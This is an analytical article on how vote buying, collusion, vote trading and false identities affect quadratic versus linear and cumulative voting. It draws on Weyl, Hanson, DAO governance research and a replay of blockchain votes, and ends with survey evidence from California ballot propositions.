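| 25 | 5 | 13% | 2 | 25 | 25% | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 100 | 100% | 1 |

A voter who sells 4 of their 100 credits gives the buyer 2 quadratic votes, a fifth of a full ballot, and can still cast 9.8 votes with the other 96. Five such sellers provide a full ballot and together give up only about a tenth of one. Under linear pricing, it takes 25 such sellers to provide a full ballot, and together they give up a full ballot. If sellers ask only to be compensated for the votes they lose, the buyer pays about a tenth as much under quadratic pricing.

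These figures assume people can cast fractions of a vote. With whole votes only, a seller who had put all their credits on one option drops from ten votes to nine. But a voter who has cast eight votes for one option and four for another has 20 credits left over, and can sell 16 of them, worth four votes to the buyer, without giving up any of their own votes.

The last row of the table shows that the price rule makes no difference to someone who buys whole ballots. A voter who doesn't care about any of the questions may sell the whole ballot cheaply under either system. Quadratic pricing adds a second group of potential sellers, people who care about the result and would refuse to sell their whole ballot but might sell a few credits.

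Ford describes a buyer called Eve who ends up paying nothing. She has four credits, enough for two votes on her favourite issue. She pays four apathetic voters the equivalent of one credit each to cast one vote for her, then covers the cost by selling the use of her own four credits on the same black market. Her side ends up with four votes instead of two.

### Bribery when voting power depends on holdings

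Members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) make decisions by voting online under rules written into blockchain software. Most DAOs weight votes by how many tokens each member holds. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) examine how bribery would change if a DAO switched from one vote per token to giving each holding votes equal to its square root.

The change gives small accounts a larger share of the vote. If their owners still accept the same bribes, a briber can buy a larger share for the same money. Austgen and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing a result also becomes cheaper if these small holders own enough tokens to decide the vote.

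For example, suppose one person holds 100 tokens, 120 people hold one each, and every small holder would sell their vote for $10. With one vote per token, there are 220 votes, and a briber needs 111 small holders for a majority, at a cost of $1,110. If each person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, the large holder has 10 of 130 votes, so the briber needs only 66 small holders and the cost falls to $660.

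The result depends on the bribes staying the same. Austgen and colleagues expect this only where people have little interest in how the organisation is run. They note that small holders who take governance seriously may ask for larger bribes once their votes count for more, which would offset the briber's gain.

Their proof also compares the cost of bribing the same small holders under both rules, although a briber may have cheaper options. If the large holder in the example would sell for $200, a majority at one vote per token costs $310, including $110 for eleven small holders. A majority under the square-root rule still costs $660, so it is cheaper only if the large holder asks for more than $550. Austgen and colleagues do expect large holders to be expensive to bribe, because their votes are more likely to decide the result.

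The theorem does not apply to issued credits, because when everyone has the same budget, each voter has the same share of the total voting power under either price.

### Buying credits together

When voters buy credits with money, a group can spread its spending over its members and can also spend more than they would separately. To illustrate the spreading, Goodman and Porter return to the proposal with 200 opponents who would each lose $1.01 and one supporter who would gain $100, and add three supporters who would gain $1 each. With pivotality still at 1 in 25, the four supporters acting alone buy 2.06 votes and lose to the opponents' 4.04.

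Goodman and Porter then suppose that the four split the $4 the main supporter would have spent, and each buys one vote for $1. Goodman and Porter add the 0.02 votes that each of the other three would have bought anyway, for a total of 4.06 votes, which is enough to win.

This total comes from pricing the two purchases separately. The first 0.02 votes cost a person 0.04 cents, but someone who already has one vote must pay about 4 cents for another 0.02. If the purchases are priced together, the group can buy about 4.0 votes with its money and the proposal still fails. But this correction does little to defend quadratic voting, because the supporters could win by spending another 8 cents between them.

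If the group also chose how much to spend in total, it would buy many more votes. The four members together have $103 at stake, so each should keep buying until the next vote costs a twenty-fifth of that, or $4.12. Each then buys 2.06 votes, giving the group about 8.2 votes for $17. The proposal passes easily, although its opponents stand to lose $202 in total.

Spreading the money helps only if the members would otherwise spend different amounts, and Goodman and Porter show that the gain increases with the difference. Four supporters with $25.75 at stake each would already be spending equally, so they would gain nothing from spreading the money. They would still quadruple their votes, from 2.06 to 8.2, by taking account of one another's stakes. In the original group, the three small supporters would want the main supporter to reimburse them, since each would be spending more than they could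 gain from the proposal.

At a flat price of $1 a vote, spreading the money among voters would gain nothing, and the main supporter wouldn't need any help. A vote is worth $4 to the main supporter and about 4 cents to each opponent, so no opponent buys one and the main supporter can win with a single vote. When credits cost money, linear pricing removes this gain from collusion only by letting the person with the most at stake win alone.

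Goodman and Porter also argue that banning vote buying would not stop rich supporters from getting around the rising price, because they could pay for campaigning. Suppose each dollar of advertising brings in a tenth of a vote. A supporter with $100 should buy five votes for $25, because beyond that point a dollar brings in more votes through advertising. Spending the other $75 on advertising brings in 7.5 votes, for a total of 12.5, compared with 10 if the supporter spent the whole $100 on votes. Every large donor to the campaign should spend the same $25 on votes and the rest on advertising, much as if they had agreed to split their purchases.

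### How large a coalition has to be

In his 2015 draft, Weyl estimates how many people would have to collude to do serious harm when a large electorate buys votes on one question. He assumes the worst case, in which the colluders have the strongest preferences on one side and know exactly how much the result is worth to each of them. They share the purchases equally, and a group of M members buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

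Under quadratic voting, a group of colluding extremists is most dangerous when one side clearly has more at stake, because most people then buy few votes. If it takes 1,000 votes to overturn the result, one extremist would have to pay $1 million, but ten could each buy 100 votes for $10,000.

Weyl gives rough sizes for his California referendum case:

| Conditions | Colluders needed for serious harm |
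|---|---|
| Nobody suspects them and they all keep their promises | 3 to 7 |
| Nobody suspects them, but members may break their promises, in a lopsided contest | Nearly 100 |
| Other voters expect collusion | About 1,000 |

He admits that the first figure is hardly better than the two people needed to manipulate Vickrey's scheme. The case for quadratic voting therefore depends on how hard it is to keep a colluding group together and on how other voters respond to the group.

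In a close contest, each member of a colluding group has a reason to buy fewer votes than they promised, because they pay the full cost of their votes while the whole group shares the benefit. Weyl expects this to prevent most of the harm from collusion. In a lopsided contest, the deal is partly self-enforcing, because once some members have bought half the votes needed, the others can tip the result by buying the rest.

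If other voters suspect collusion, they expect a closer result and buy more votes, and the group then has to outbid them. With 100 colluders drawn from the strongest opponents of same-sex marriage, Weyl puts the inefficiency at about 0.5%, compared with 0.058% without collusion. A group of 1,000 would be hard to hide from the authorities.

Weyl calls the general results behind these figures claims, the more certain of his two categories. The figures also depend on how common very strong preferences are. If there is an upper limit on how much anyone cares, a small, unsuspected group can do lasting harm however large the electorate is, and the temptation to break promises offers no more protection than it does in Vickrey's scheme. In the 2017 published version, Weyl restated the claims as propositions, which still rested on conjectures. He again concluded that incentives to defect or the reactions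 of other voters would deter all but very large-scale collusion.

Georgescu and colleagues cite Weyl as proving that a coalition must be very large to do serious harm (in California, on the order of the square root of the electorate). In the 2015 draft, that rate applies only if other voters expect collusion and there is an upper limit on how much any voter cares about the outcome. It therefore doesn't rule out serious harm by a group of three to seven voters whom others don't suspect of colluding.

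When voters spend issued credits, ten people who care only about the same question already spend their whole budgets on it, so they gain nothing by pooling their stakes. The danger comes from people with different priorities who trade votes. Other voters are also less able to respond to suspected collusion, because they can only move credits from other questions.

### What coordination gains under linear pricing

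Under linear pricing, a deal cannot increase the number of votes that a group's credits buy, but it can change who wins. The two residents who lost the library and the playground by 104 votes to 100 could take turns. If both put all their credits on the library this year and on the playground next year, they win one question each year by 200 to 104. Traders under quadratic pricing can win both questions in the same year, so the linear deal is less valuable and one resident has to wait, but both residents do better than if they lost both questions.

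Placement matters most in elections for several seats. Suppose a group has a share s of the votes on a cumulative ballot with D seats to fill, and wants to win d of them. It can give each of d candidates s/d of all the votes. To stop one of these candidates, the other voters need D − d + 1 candidates with at least as many votes each, and the most they can give each one is (1 − s)/(D − d + 1). So the group is certain of d seats if

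s/d > (1 − s)/(D − d + 1)

which simplifies to s > d/(D + 1).

With five seats, a group needs just over a sixth of the votes to be certain of one seat. Ford puts the share at which plumping wins a seat slightly higher, at one-fifth.

The same reasoning works for a quadratic ballot on which every voter has the same number of credits. Each member of the group splits their budget equally among the d candidates, and the opponents do the same with theirs. The group is then certain of d seats if s is greater than √d/(√d + √(D − d + 1)). For five seats, the group's share must be more than:

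| Seats the group wants | Cumulative | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 69.1% |

In a five-seat election, a minority needs almost twice as many voters to secure a seat under quadratic pricing as under cumulative voting. Quadratic pricing favours groups that back many candidates, because members get more votes in total when they spread their credits. A majority of 70% can take all five seats, but under cumulative voting it can be sure of only four.

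The thresholds assume that both sides place their votes well, and on a cumulative ballot a mistake can lose a side seats it could have won. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and elects five directors by cumulative voting. A majority with 600 shares has 3,000 votes and a minority with 400 has 2,000. The table shows how many seats each side wins, majority first, if each divides its votes equally among its own candidates.

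| | Minority backs two (1,000 votes each) | Minority backs three (about 667 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority backs three (1,000 votes each) | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| Majority backs four (750 each) | 3–2 | 4–1 |
| Majority backs five (600 each) | 3–2 | 2–3 |

If the majority spreads its votes over five candidates and the minority concentrates on three, the minority wins three seats and controls the board with 40% of the shares. The minority takes a risk by backing three, because it wins only one seat if the majority backs four. The majority can guarantee itself three seats by backing three candidates, but then it cannot win a fourth.

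The same mistake would do no harm on a quadratic ballot. If 600 of 1,000 voters each divided 100 credits equally among five candidates, each candidate would get about 2,683 votes. The other 400 voters, dividing their credits equally among three candidates, could give each only about 2,309, so the majority would win all five seats.

A group also has to divide its votes evenly among its own candidates. If holders of 300 of the minority's 400 shares give all their votes to one popular candidate and the other holders give theirs to a second, the two candidates get 1,500 and 500 votes. The second loses if the majority has five candidates with 600 votes each, although an even split would have elected both. Political parties in Illinois faced similar decisions about how many candidates to nominate under cumulative voting.

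### Are voting blocs a problem?

The economist Robin Hanson worried that quadratic voting would give too much power to groups that can vote as a bloc. In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, he started from the idea that people make more effort when they are more likely to decide the result. A bloc is more likely to decide it than a single voter, so its members have more reason to turn out and inform themselves. He argued that this advantage levels off under ordinary voting once members are sure to vote and know what they want, but keeps growing with the size of the bloc under quadratic voting, because members also have a reason to buy more votes.

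Hanson later added a correction that blocs also gain by trading votes among their members, and that this gain keeps growing with bloc size under both ordinary and quadratic voting. A reader argued that Hanson had the comparison backwards, because a higher exponent p in the price rule gives people more reason to collude, and one-person-one-vote is the extreme case in which p is infinite. On this view, political parties are an open and organised form of collusion.

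Hanson's original argument and the reader's reply apply to different kinds of collusion. When people with issued credits trade across k questions, they multiply each tally by k to the power 1 − 1/p. When M people with equal stakes buy votes together on one question, they multiply their total by M to the power 1/(p − 1), if their pivotality stays the same. For groups of four, the gains are:

| Price rule | Trading issued credits across four questions | Buying votes together on one question |
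|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| p = 2 (quadratic) | 2 times | 4 times |
| p = 3 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| p very large (one vote on each question) | 4 times | No gain |

The reader is right about trading. When voters have one vote on each question, four people who each care about a different question can trade so that each gets four votes on their own. Hanson is also right that quadratic voting rewards a bloc that buys votes together, while one-person-one-vote does not. The reader's argument is the relevant one for ballots with issued credits. By that argument, trading adds the most votes on the ordinary ballot, fewer under quadratic voting and none under cumulative voting.

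Whether trading is wrong is also debatable. Parents who want a playground and cyclists who want a bike lane may agree to support both projects, and many people would consider that a normal part of politics. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) similarly compares collusion to forming a political party. In its example, two voters agree to promote the same alternative by misreporting their preferences, which increases their combined influence under most voting systems. The paper concludes that voting systems cannot avoid collusion.

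This defence is harder to accept for a ballot meant to measure how much people care. When the two residents trade, the library gets 14.1 votes, as many as if one person had spent 200 credits. Anyone reading the result would overestimate the strength of feeling behind it. On a cumulative ballot, the library gets 100 votes with or without the trade, though the credits may come from someone who doesn't care about libraries.

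Trading need not distort the result if everyone does it equally. If every voter cared about one question and belonged to a trading group of four, all the quadratic tallies would double and the winners would stay the same. But some people can coordinate more easily than others. Members of a union or a church already know and trust one another, while people who have just moved to the town may have nobody to trade with. Parties can also publish recommended ballots for their supporters, and a secret ballot would not prevent this.

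*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) discusses the same difficulty for quadratic funding, a related system in which a central fund adds more money to projects that attract many small contributions. It calls collusion "perhaps the greatest challenge", because efforts to prevent it can conflict with efforts to build a community. It suggests that the best response will differ between a small town, where people are friendly and know one another, and a blockchain community, where members are diverse and have little trust in each other.

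## Theory: what false identities gain under each price

A person who votes under several names can make the same deals as a colluding group without having to find or trust partners. The gain depends on where the credits come from. The table shows how many votes L identities can cast for one option, as a multiple of what one identity can cast.

| Source of credits | Linear price | Quadratic price |
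|---|---|---|
| Issued to each registered voter | L | L |
| A fixed stock, divided equally among accounts | 1 | √L |
| Bought with money, in whatever amount suits the buyer | 1 | L |

### Issued credits

Suppose a city issues 100 credits to every registered resident, and one resident registers 20 times. On a cumulative ballot, they can put 2,000 votes on one project instead of 100. On a quadratic ballot, they can put 200 votes on it instead of 10. Either way they have the influence of 20 people, as they would under one-person-one-vote. Linear pricing gives no protection here, because the city issues another 100 credits for each false name.

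Quadratic pricing limits how many votes extra credits can add under a single name. If a clerical error gave one resident 2,000 credits, they could cast only about 45 votes for a project. The same credits split evenly over 20 registrations would yield 200 votes, so the accuracy of the voter list matters more than the accuracy of the budgets.

A cumulative ballot may even be easier to attack with false identities than a quadratic one. Suppose each honest voter splits 100 credits equally among four projects on either ballot, and 400 of them include a library while 300 include a playground. The library leads by 2,500 votes on the cumulative ballot and by 500 on the quadratic one. A fraudster who puts every credit on the playground needs 26 identities to overtake the library on the cumulative ballot and 51 on the quadratic one. The difference disappears if honest voters also put all their credits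 on one project, as the theory predicts they will under linear pricing.

### A fixed stock of tokens or shares

Shareholders and token holders cannot create voting power by opening another account. They can only divide what they own. Here is what happens when someone divides 10,000 tokens equally:

| Accounts | Tokens in each | Linear votes in all | Quadratic votes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
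| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Under quadratic pricing, w tokens split equally among L accounts give L × √(w/L) = √L × √w votes, which is √L times the total from one account. L vote traders gain the same factor when they divide their budgets among one another's questions. The last row assumes that the software accepts fractions of tokens and votes. If it accepts only whole tokens, the total cannot exceed 10,000.

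Organisations adopt square-root voting to reduce the power of large holders, but it does so only when those holders keep their tokens in one account. Someone who divides 10,000 tokens equally among 100 accounts has as many votes as someone with a million tokens in one.

When v votes cost v to the power p, splitting a stock among L accounts multiplies the votes by L to the power 1 − 1/p. For 100 accounts, the factor is about 1.5 when p is 1.1, 4.6 when it is 1.5, 10 when it is 2 and 22 when it is 3. Moving the price closer to linear reduces the gain from splitting, but only a linear price (p = 1) removes it.

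### One buyer under several names

When credits cost money, false names make votes cheaper under quadratic pricing. One person buying 1,000 votes pays $1 million. If that person instead buys 50 votes under each of 20 names, each name's votes cost $2,500 and the total is $50,000. In general, V votes cost V² under one name and V²/L when split equally among L names.

The lower price also makes it worthwhile to buy more votes. Someone who would gain $100 from a proposal and thinks each vote has a 1 in 25 chance of deciding the result buys two votes for $4. With five names, they buy two votes under each, or ten votes for $20. So when buyers can choose how much to spend, L names multiply their votes by L, rather than by √L as with a fixed stock.

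Weyl estimates how many names a fraudster would need to do serious harm in a large electorate that buys votes on one question. He assumes the fraudster is the person with the strongest preference. For his California referendum case, the results depend heavily on what other voters expect:

| Conditions | Growth with the number of voters, N | Names needed in California |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody suspects fraud | Sixth root of N | One to two dozen |
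| Other voters partly expect fraud | N to the power 2/3 | Hundreds of thousands |

California had about 37 million people at the time. The sixth root of that number is about 18 and its two-thirds power is about 110,000, so the estimates are only orders of magnitude. They differ so much because voters who expect fraud buy more votes themselves, as in his analysis of collusion.

Weyl put the number of members an unsuspected coalition needs at three to seven. An unsuspected fraudster needs more names than that, because false names add no stake. Ten colluders with equal stakes have ten times the total stake of one such person using ten names, so at a given pivotality they buy ten times as many votes.

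Like Weyl's results on collusion, this result is unproved and depends on how common very strong preferences are. If there is a limit to how much anyone cares, an unsuspected fraudster in a lopsided contest may need only a fixed number of false identities, however large the electorate is. In an evenly balanced contest, the number would have to grow with the square root of the electorate's size.

Weyl expects the authorities to notice even a small fraud, because the fraudster still has to make unusually large purchases. That is plausible in a state election where a public agency sells the votes, but much less so on a blockchain where nobody knows who owns which account. Quadratic voting still does better than Vickrey's scheme. Weyl says anyone who can pass as two people can break that scheme by reporting such a large value under each name that the other never decides the result, so neither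 has to pay.

At a flat price of $1 a vote, 1,000 votes cost $1,000 whether the buyer uses one name or many, so a buyer has no reason to invent voters. But the person with the most at stake can already outbid everyone else under their own name.

Linear pricing also does not prevent false claims on the money that Posner and Weyl's scheme returns to voters. In their town of a thousand people, where each resident would otherwise get back $10, someone with 19 false names would collect about $196, whatever the price of votes.

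### Why only linear pricing rewards neither splitting nor merging

The table of token holdings shows that linear pricing does not reward splitting. A short proof shows that linear pricing is the only rule that rewards neither splitting nor merging.

Let f(w) be the number of votes an account with w tokens can cast. If splitting an account never increases its votes, then for any two amounts a and b

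f(a + b) ≥ f(a) + f(b)

If merging two accounts never increases their votes, then

f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b)

Both conditions hold only if the two sides are equal. Two equal accounts then have twice the votes of one, so f(2w) = 2f(w), and by the same reasoning f(nw) = n × f(w) for any whole number n. It follows that half a token gives half as many votes as a whole token, and the same proportion holds for every other fraction. Votes cannot be negative, so adding tokens never reduces them. If w is not a fraction, f(w) must therefore lie between the votes for fractions just below and just above w. Since those fractions can be as close to w as we like, f(w) = w × f(1) for every w, which is a linear rule.

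Müller, Penzkofer and colleagues (2020), in *On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols*, prove a version of this for the cryptocurrency IOTA. Computers on a network settle a yes-or-no question by repeatedly asking a random sample of other computers for their opinions and adjusting their own. Each computer has a weight, and Müller and colleagues call a rule fair if splitting one computer's weight between two, or merging two computers' weights into one, leaves the owner's influence unchanged. If all replies count equally, the rule is fair only if the chance of being asked is proportional to weight.

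Their proof concerns shares of influence rather than numbers of votes, but the conclusion is the same. If splitting adds d votes to an account that had v of the S total votes, its share changes from v/S to (v + d)/(S + d). If anyone else has votes, the share rises only when d is greater than zero.

Müller and colleagues also show that the counting procedure can undermine linear weights. Suppose a network picks computers at random without regard to weight, then weights their replies. One computer has two-thirds of the weight and another has one-third. If the network picks only one computer, each has half the influence, because a single reply decides the outcome whatever its weight. The owner of the larger computer can raise their influence to two-thirds by splitting that computer into two of equal weight. This problem does not arise in an ordinary election, where every ballot is counted.

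Research on Bitcoin reaches a similar result for monetary rewards. Bitcoin rewards "miners", who contribute computing power to maintain its records, and a miner's expected reward is proportional to the power they contribute. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) finds that this proportional rule is the only one that pays out the whole reward, treats miners with equal power equally, and gives miners no reason to split or merge.

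Ten units of computing power are enough to illustrate their argument. If ten miners have one unit each, each must receive a tenth of the reward. Suppose instead that one miner has three units and seven others have one each. If the large miner received less than three-tenths of the reward, they would gain by splitting into three miners with one unit each. If they received more, three miners with one unit each would gain by merging. The same reasoning applies to any number of large miners, taken one at a time.

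Chen and colleagues give the example of a square-root rule, which rewards splitting but not merging. A rule based on squares does the opposite. Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, also find that anonymous miners have no reason to merge or invent identities only if rewards are equivalent to Bitcoin's.

These results assume that accounts cost nothing to run and that people care only about their average reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk and one winner takes the whole reward, no rule that pays anything can remove both the incentive to split and the incentive to merge. This helps explain why miners form pools, which give them a steadier income. This problem does not arise in an ordinary vote count, because a token holder gets a known number of votes rather than a chance of getting them all. But a fee for each account would give small holders a reason to merge, even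 under linear pricing.

An organiser who worries only about splitting has choices besides a linear rule. A company could give one vote for every full 100 shares. Splitting 300 shares would then never gain a vote, but two people with 150 shares each would have one vote apiece, or three in total if they pooled their shares. Giving each account votes equal to the square of its holdings would also discourage splitting, but it would strongly reward large holdings.

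However, none of these rules can give large holders less of an advantage than linear pricing does. If splitting an account into n equal parts never gains votes, an account with n times as many tokens as another must have at least n times as many votes. An organisation that cannot tell who owns its accounts must therefore either reward splitting or give large holders at least a proportional say.

### The conflict with efficient pricing

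Lalley and Weyl's theorem about efficient pricing covers prices at which each additional vote costs at least as much as the one before. At any such price, buying votes through two accounts costs no more than buying them through one. Under quadratic pricing, for example, ten votes cost $100 through one account but $50 if split evenly between two. Unless every vote costs the same, splitting some purchases saves money.

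Among the prices Lalley and Weyl consider, only the quadratic price is efficient and only the linear price gives no reason to split, so none has both properties. Neither Lalley and Weyl nor Müller and colleagues draw this conclusion, but it follows from combining their proofs. An intermediate price such as p = 1.5 still rewards splitting and no longer guarantees that the side with more at stake wins.

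The conflict arises because organisers have to price each account separately. If they know which accounts belong to the same person, they can charge for that person's total, so ten votes cost $100 however the person divides them. Quadratic pricing then keeps its advantage, but organisers have to check identities.

Neither argument helps an organiser who gives every voter equal credits for a single ballot, because the theorem does not cover such credits and linear pricing does not stop false identities from receiving them.

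### What account fees change

Supporters of square-root voting on blockchains have argued that the fees for transferring tokens to a new account and voting from it would make splitting too expensive. *Concave is the New Linear* examines this defence for an attacker who wants as many votes as possible from a fixed budget of tokens and doesn't mind what happens to the tokens afterwards.

The paper first shows that under any rule based only on account balances, an attacker's votes can grow at least in proportion to their tokens. If an account with 100 tokens can cast some number of votes, an attacker with 10,000 tokens can open 100 such accounts and cast 100 times as many. Fees only increase the number of tokens needed for each account.

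Under a square-root rule, each extra token in an account adds fewer votes than the one before, so moving tokens from a fuller account to an emptier one increases the total votes. For example, 100 tokens produce 12.6 votes when split 90–10 between two accounts and 14.1 when split evenly. The attacker therefore gets the most votes by putting the same amount in every account.

It remains to choose how many accounts to open. Suppose each costs c tokens in fees and holds x tokens when the vote takes place. It uses up x + c tokens and casts √x votes, so the attacker gets

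√x / (x + c)

votes per token. This is highest when x = c. The attacker should spend half the budget on fees and keep the other half as voting balances, with each account holding as much as it cost to set up and use. Substituting c for x gives 1/(2√c) votes per token. With a budget of A tokens, after any one-off cost of preparing the attack, the total is close to A/(2√c). It can fall slightly short because the number of accounts has to be whole, but the shortfall becomes negligible as the budget grows.

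The table applies this formula to two budgets:

| | Votes from 10,000 tokens | Votes from 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One account, no fees | 100 | 1,000 |
| Many accounts, fee of 1 token each | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Many accounts, fee of 4 tokens each | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| Many accounts, fee of 100 tokens each | 500 | 50,000 |
| Many accounts, fee of 2,500 tokens each | 100 | 10,000 |

Quadrupling the fee halves the attacker's votes. But at any fee, an attacker with 100 times as many tokens gets 100 times as many votes, whereas an honest voter with one account gets only ten times as many.

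A fee of 2,500 tokens would remove the gain from splitting for someone with 10,000 tokens. But someone with a million tokens would still get ten times as many votes by splitting them as by keeping them in one account, and the fee would shut out everyone with fewer than 2,500. Fees high enough to stop large holders from splitting would therefore exclude the small holders whom square-root voting is meant to help.

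A minimum balance works much like a fee. If each account costs one token and must hold at least 100, an attacker with 10,000 tokens can open 99 accounts and cast 990 votes. The paper proves that the attacker's votes also grow in proportion to their tokens under logarithmic rules and under powers between zero and one other than the square root. Refundable deposits tie up the attacker's money but return it later, and a rule that accounts must exist for months before a vote only requires the attacker to plan ahead. A fee that rose with each additional account could stop splitting, but the organisation would have to know which accounts had the same owner.

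### Replaying 50 blockchain votes

To estimate what an attack might cost, the paper replays real votes from five DAOs: the naming service ENS, the lending platform Compound, the token exchange Uniswap, and Arbitrum and ZKsync, two networks built on Ethereum. It uses the ten most recent completed proposals from each as of April 2026. For each proposal, it recalculates every account's votes under several rules, then calculates the budget an attacker would need to match all participants' combined votes.

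The calculation uses token prices from the day each proposal appeared and historical transaction fees, and treats the one-off cost of preparing the attack as zero. These are the average budgets under linear and quadratic voting:

| Organisation | Linear | Quadratic, with splitting | Linear budget divided by quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
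| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

At Uniswap, an attacker would need about $303 million under linear voting, but only about $74,900, split across many accounts, under quadratic voting. The quadratic rule also shrinks the votes of honest large holders, so the paper checks how much of the difference comes from splitting. With the same $74,900 in one account, the attacker would have only 1/259 of the votes they needed.

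These two Uniswap figures imply an attack with roughly 130,000 accounts, each costing about 28 cents in fees and holding about 28 cents in tokens. That many transactions could raise the fees, which the replay holds at their historical level. But even if fees rose fourfold, the attacker's budget would only double, to about $150,000.

Reducing the voting weight of large accounts more steeply makes the attack even cheaper. When votes equal the fourth root of an account's tokens, the budget for attacking Uniswap falls to about $1,300. An organisation that chose a higher p to counter concentrated ownership would therefore be easier to capture, unless it could also prevent holders from splitting their tokens across accounts.

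The replay may understate how well quadratic voting resists attack, because it assumes that honest voters keep their historical accounts and do not react. A visible attack could bring out more voters. Large holders would also have good reason to split their tokens across accounts under quadratic voting. If every honest Uniswap voter spent 1% of their holdings on extra accounts, the formula implies that an attacker would need about a fifth of the linear budget, or $60 million. Honest voters would have to spend about $3 million on fees to achieve this, and anyone who didn't split their tokens would lose influence to those who did.

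The budgets also measure different kinds of expense. An attacker under linear voting needs $303 million in tokens but may be able to borrow them, or sell them after the vote. Under quadratic voting, about half of the $74,900 goes on fees, which the attacker cannot recover. The ratio between the attacker's final losses could therefore be much smaller than 4,039 to 1, although raising $303 million is itself an obstacle. When honest voters disagree, however, an attacker does not need to match the votes of everyone who took part, since some of them will already be on the attacker's side.

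The linear baseline here is one-token-one-vote on yes-or-no proposals, so the replay does not compare cumulative and quadratic ballots on which everyone has an equal budget. One-token-one-vote gives no reward for splitting tokens among false identities, because the tokens carry the same number of votes in one account as in a thousand. But it leaves control with whoever holds the most tokens. On average, only about 5% of the tokens in circulation are used in a DAO vote, so a large holder may need far less than half of them to win, and does not need false identities. In November 2023, an attacker tried to take control of the treasury of a DAO called Indexed Finance by accumulating its tokens.

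## Experiments and surveys: what voters do with each ballot

In theory, a voter with a linear budget puts everything on one option, while a voter with a quadratic budget spreads credits in proportion to how much they care. A clean test would give two randomly assigned groups the same questions and number of credits, and vary only the price of a vote. Researchers have mostly compared one of the two ballots with another method, such as a rating scale or a ranking.

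### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez (2017) came closest to a direct test in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Participants said how they would vote on four propositions that might go on the state's November ballot, which concerned bilingual education, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. They then divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them.

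Casella and Sanchez then randomly assigned people to one of two ballots. After some exclusions, 306 people used storable votes, with one regular vote on each proposition and one bonus vote to add to any one of them. Another 313 used the simplified quadratic ballot with coloured votes, on which the options ranged from four blue votes worth 1 each to a single red vote worth 2. To give the votes some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

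The storable ballot was linear in the sense that the bonus vote added one vote to whichever proposition the voter chose. But voters could not move their regular votes, so a proposition could get at most two of a person's five votes, whereas a cumulative ballot would have allowed all five. The quadratic ballot had no regular votes, so anyone who cast the red vote could not vote on the other three propositions.

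All four propositions had the same outcome under majority rule and the new ballots. The immigration proposition was the closest, failing by 124.6 votes to 124.4 on the quadratic ballot. One result per ballot is weak evidence of how often the ballots would change an outcome, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates from each sample, drawing respondents at random and allowing the same person to appear more than once. Using the votes people had cast, they found that the side with fewer supporters won at least one proposition in 35% of the electorates under each ballot.

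They measured welfare by the points people had assigned, on a scale where 0% means deciding every proposition by a coin toss and 100% means giving each one to the side with more points. Storable votes scored 80%, against 72% for majority rule in the same sample, and quadratic votes scored 98%, against 95%. Storable votes closed 29% of the gap between majority rule and a perfect score, and quadratic votes closed 64%. None of the differences in welfare within either sample was statistically significant, and majority rule happened to leave much less room for improvement in the quadratic sample, so the apparent advantage of quadratic voting is uncertain.

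Some minority victories also went to the side with fewer points. Among electorates with at least one minority victory, welfare was lower than under majority rule in 28% of cases with storable votes and 36% with quadratic votes.

To compare the ballots on the same electorates, Casella and Sanchez merged the samples. Each person had used only one ballot, so they had to model how people would use the other. They also simulated a quadratic ballot that gave everyone a regular vote on each proposition as well. These are the averages over three models of voter behaviour:

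| | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic votes | Quadratic plus regular votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electorates with a minority victory | – | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| Welfare score | 90% | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Share of minority-victory electorates with lower welfare than majority rule | – | 14% | 13% | 11% |

The quadratic ballot produced almost twice as many minority victories as storable votes did. Most of that difference disappears when the quadratic ballot also has regular votes, which suggests that the regular votes, rather than the pricing rule, were the main cause. The differences in average welfare were again not statistically significant. The survey gives some support to both ballots as modest improvements on majority rule, but little reason to choose between them. A full cumulative ballot, with no regular votes to keep it close to majority rule, might have produced quite different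 results.

Mistakes did limited damage. When Casella and Sanchez simulated voters who placed their bonus or coloured votes at random, average welfare was the same as under majority rule. But a few people can matter in a close contest. In the storable-votes sample, supporters of the immigration proposition gave it more points in total than its opponents did, yet the bonus votes widened its defeat from 129–125 to 181–170. Sixteen supporters who ranked it first cast their bonus vote elsewhere, while fourteen opponents who did not rank it first cast theirs on it. The imbalance was small enough to be due to chance.

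Columbia University's *Storable votes* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants did not find the best strategy, which was hard to calculate, but they cast more votes when they cared more. The outcomes were almost as efficient as the theory predicted for perfect players.

### Do people plump?

In the California survey, 40% of the people with the quadratic ballot chose the single red vote, and fewer than 10% voted on all four propositions. Casella and Sanchez calculated that only 24% should have chosen red, given the points people had assigned. In their model, the red vote makes sense when a person's top proposition matters about 2.4 times as much as the next. People's actual choices fit a switch to red at about 1.3 times, although around half the choices did not follow this fitted rule. Many people concentrated their votes more than was optimal in the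 model, even though the red vote carried half the total weight of four blue ones.

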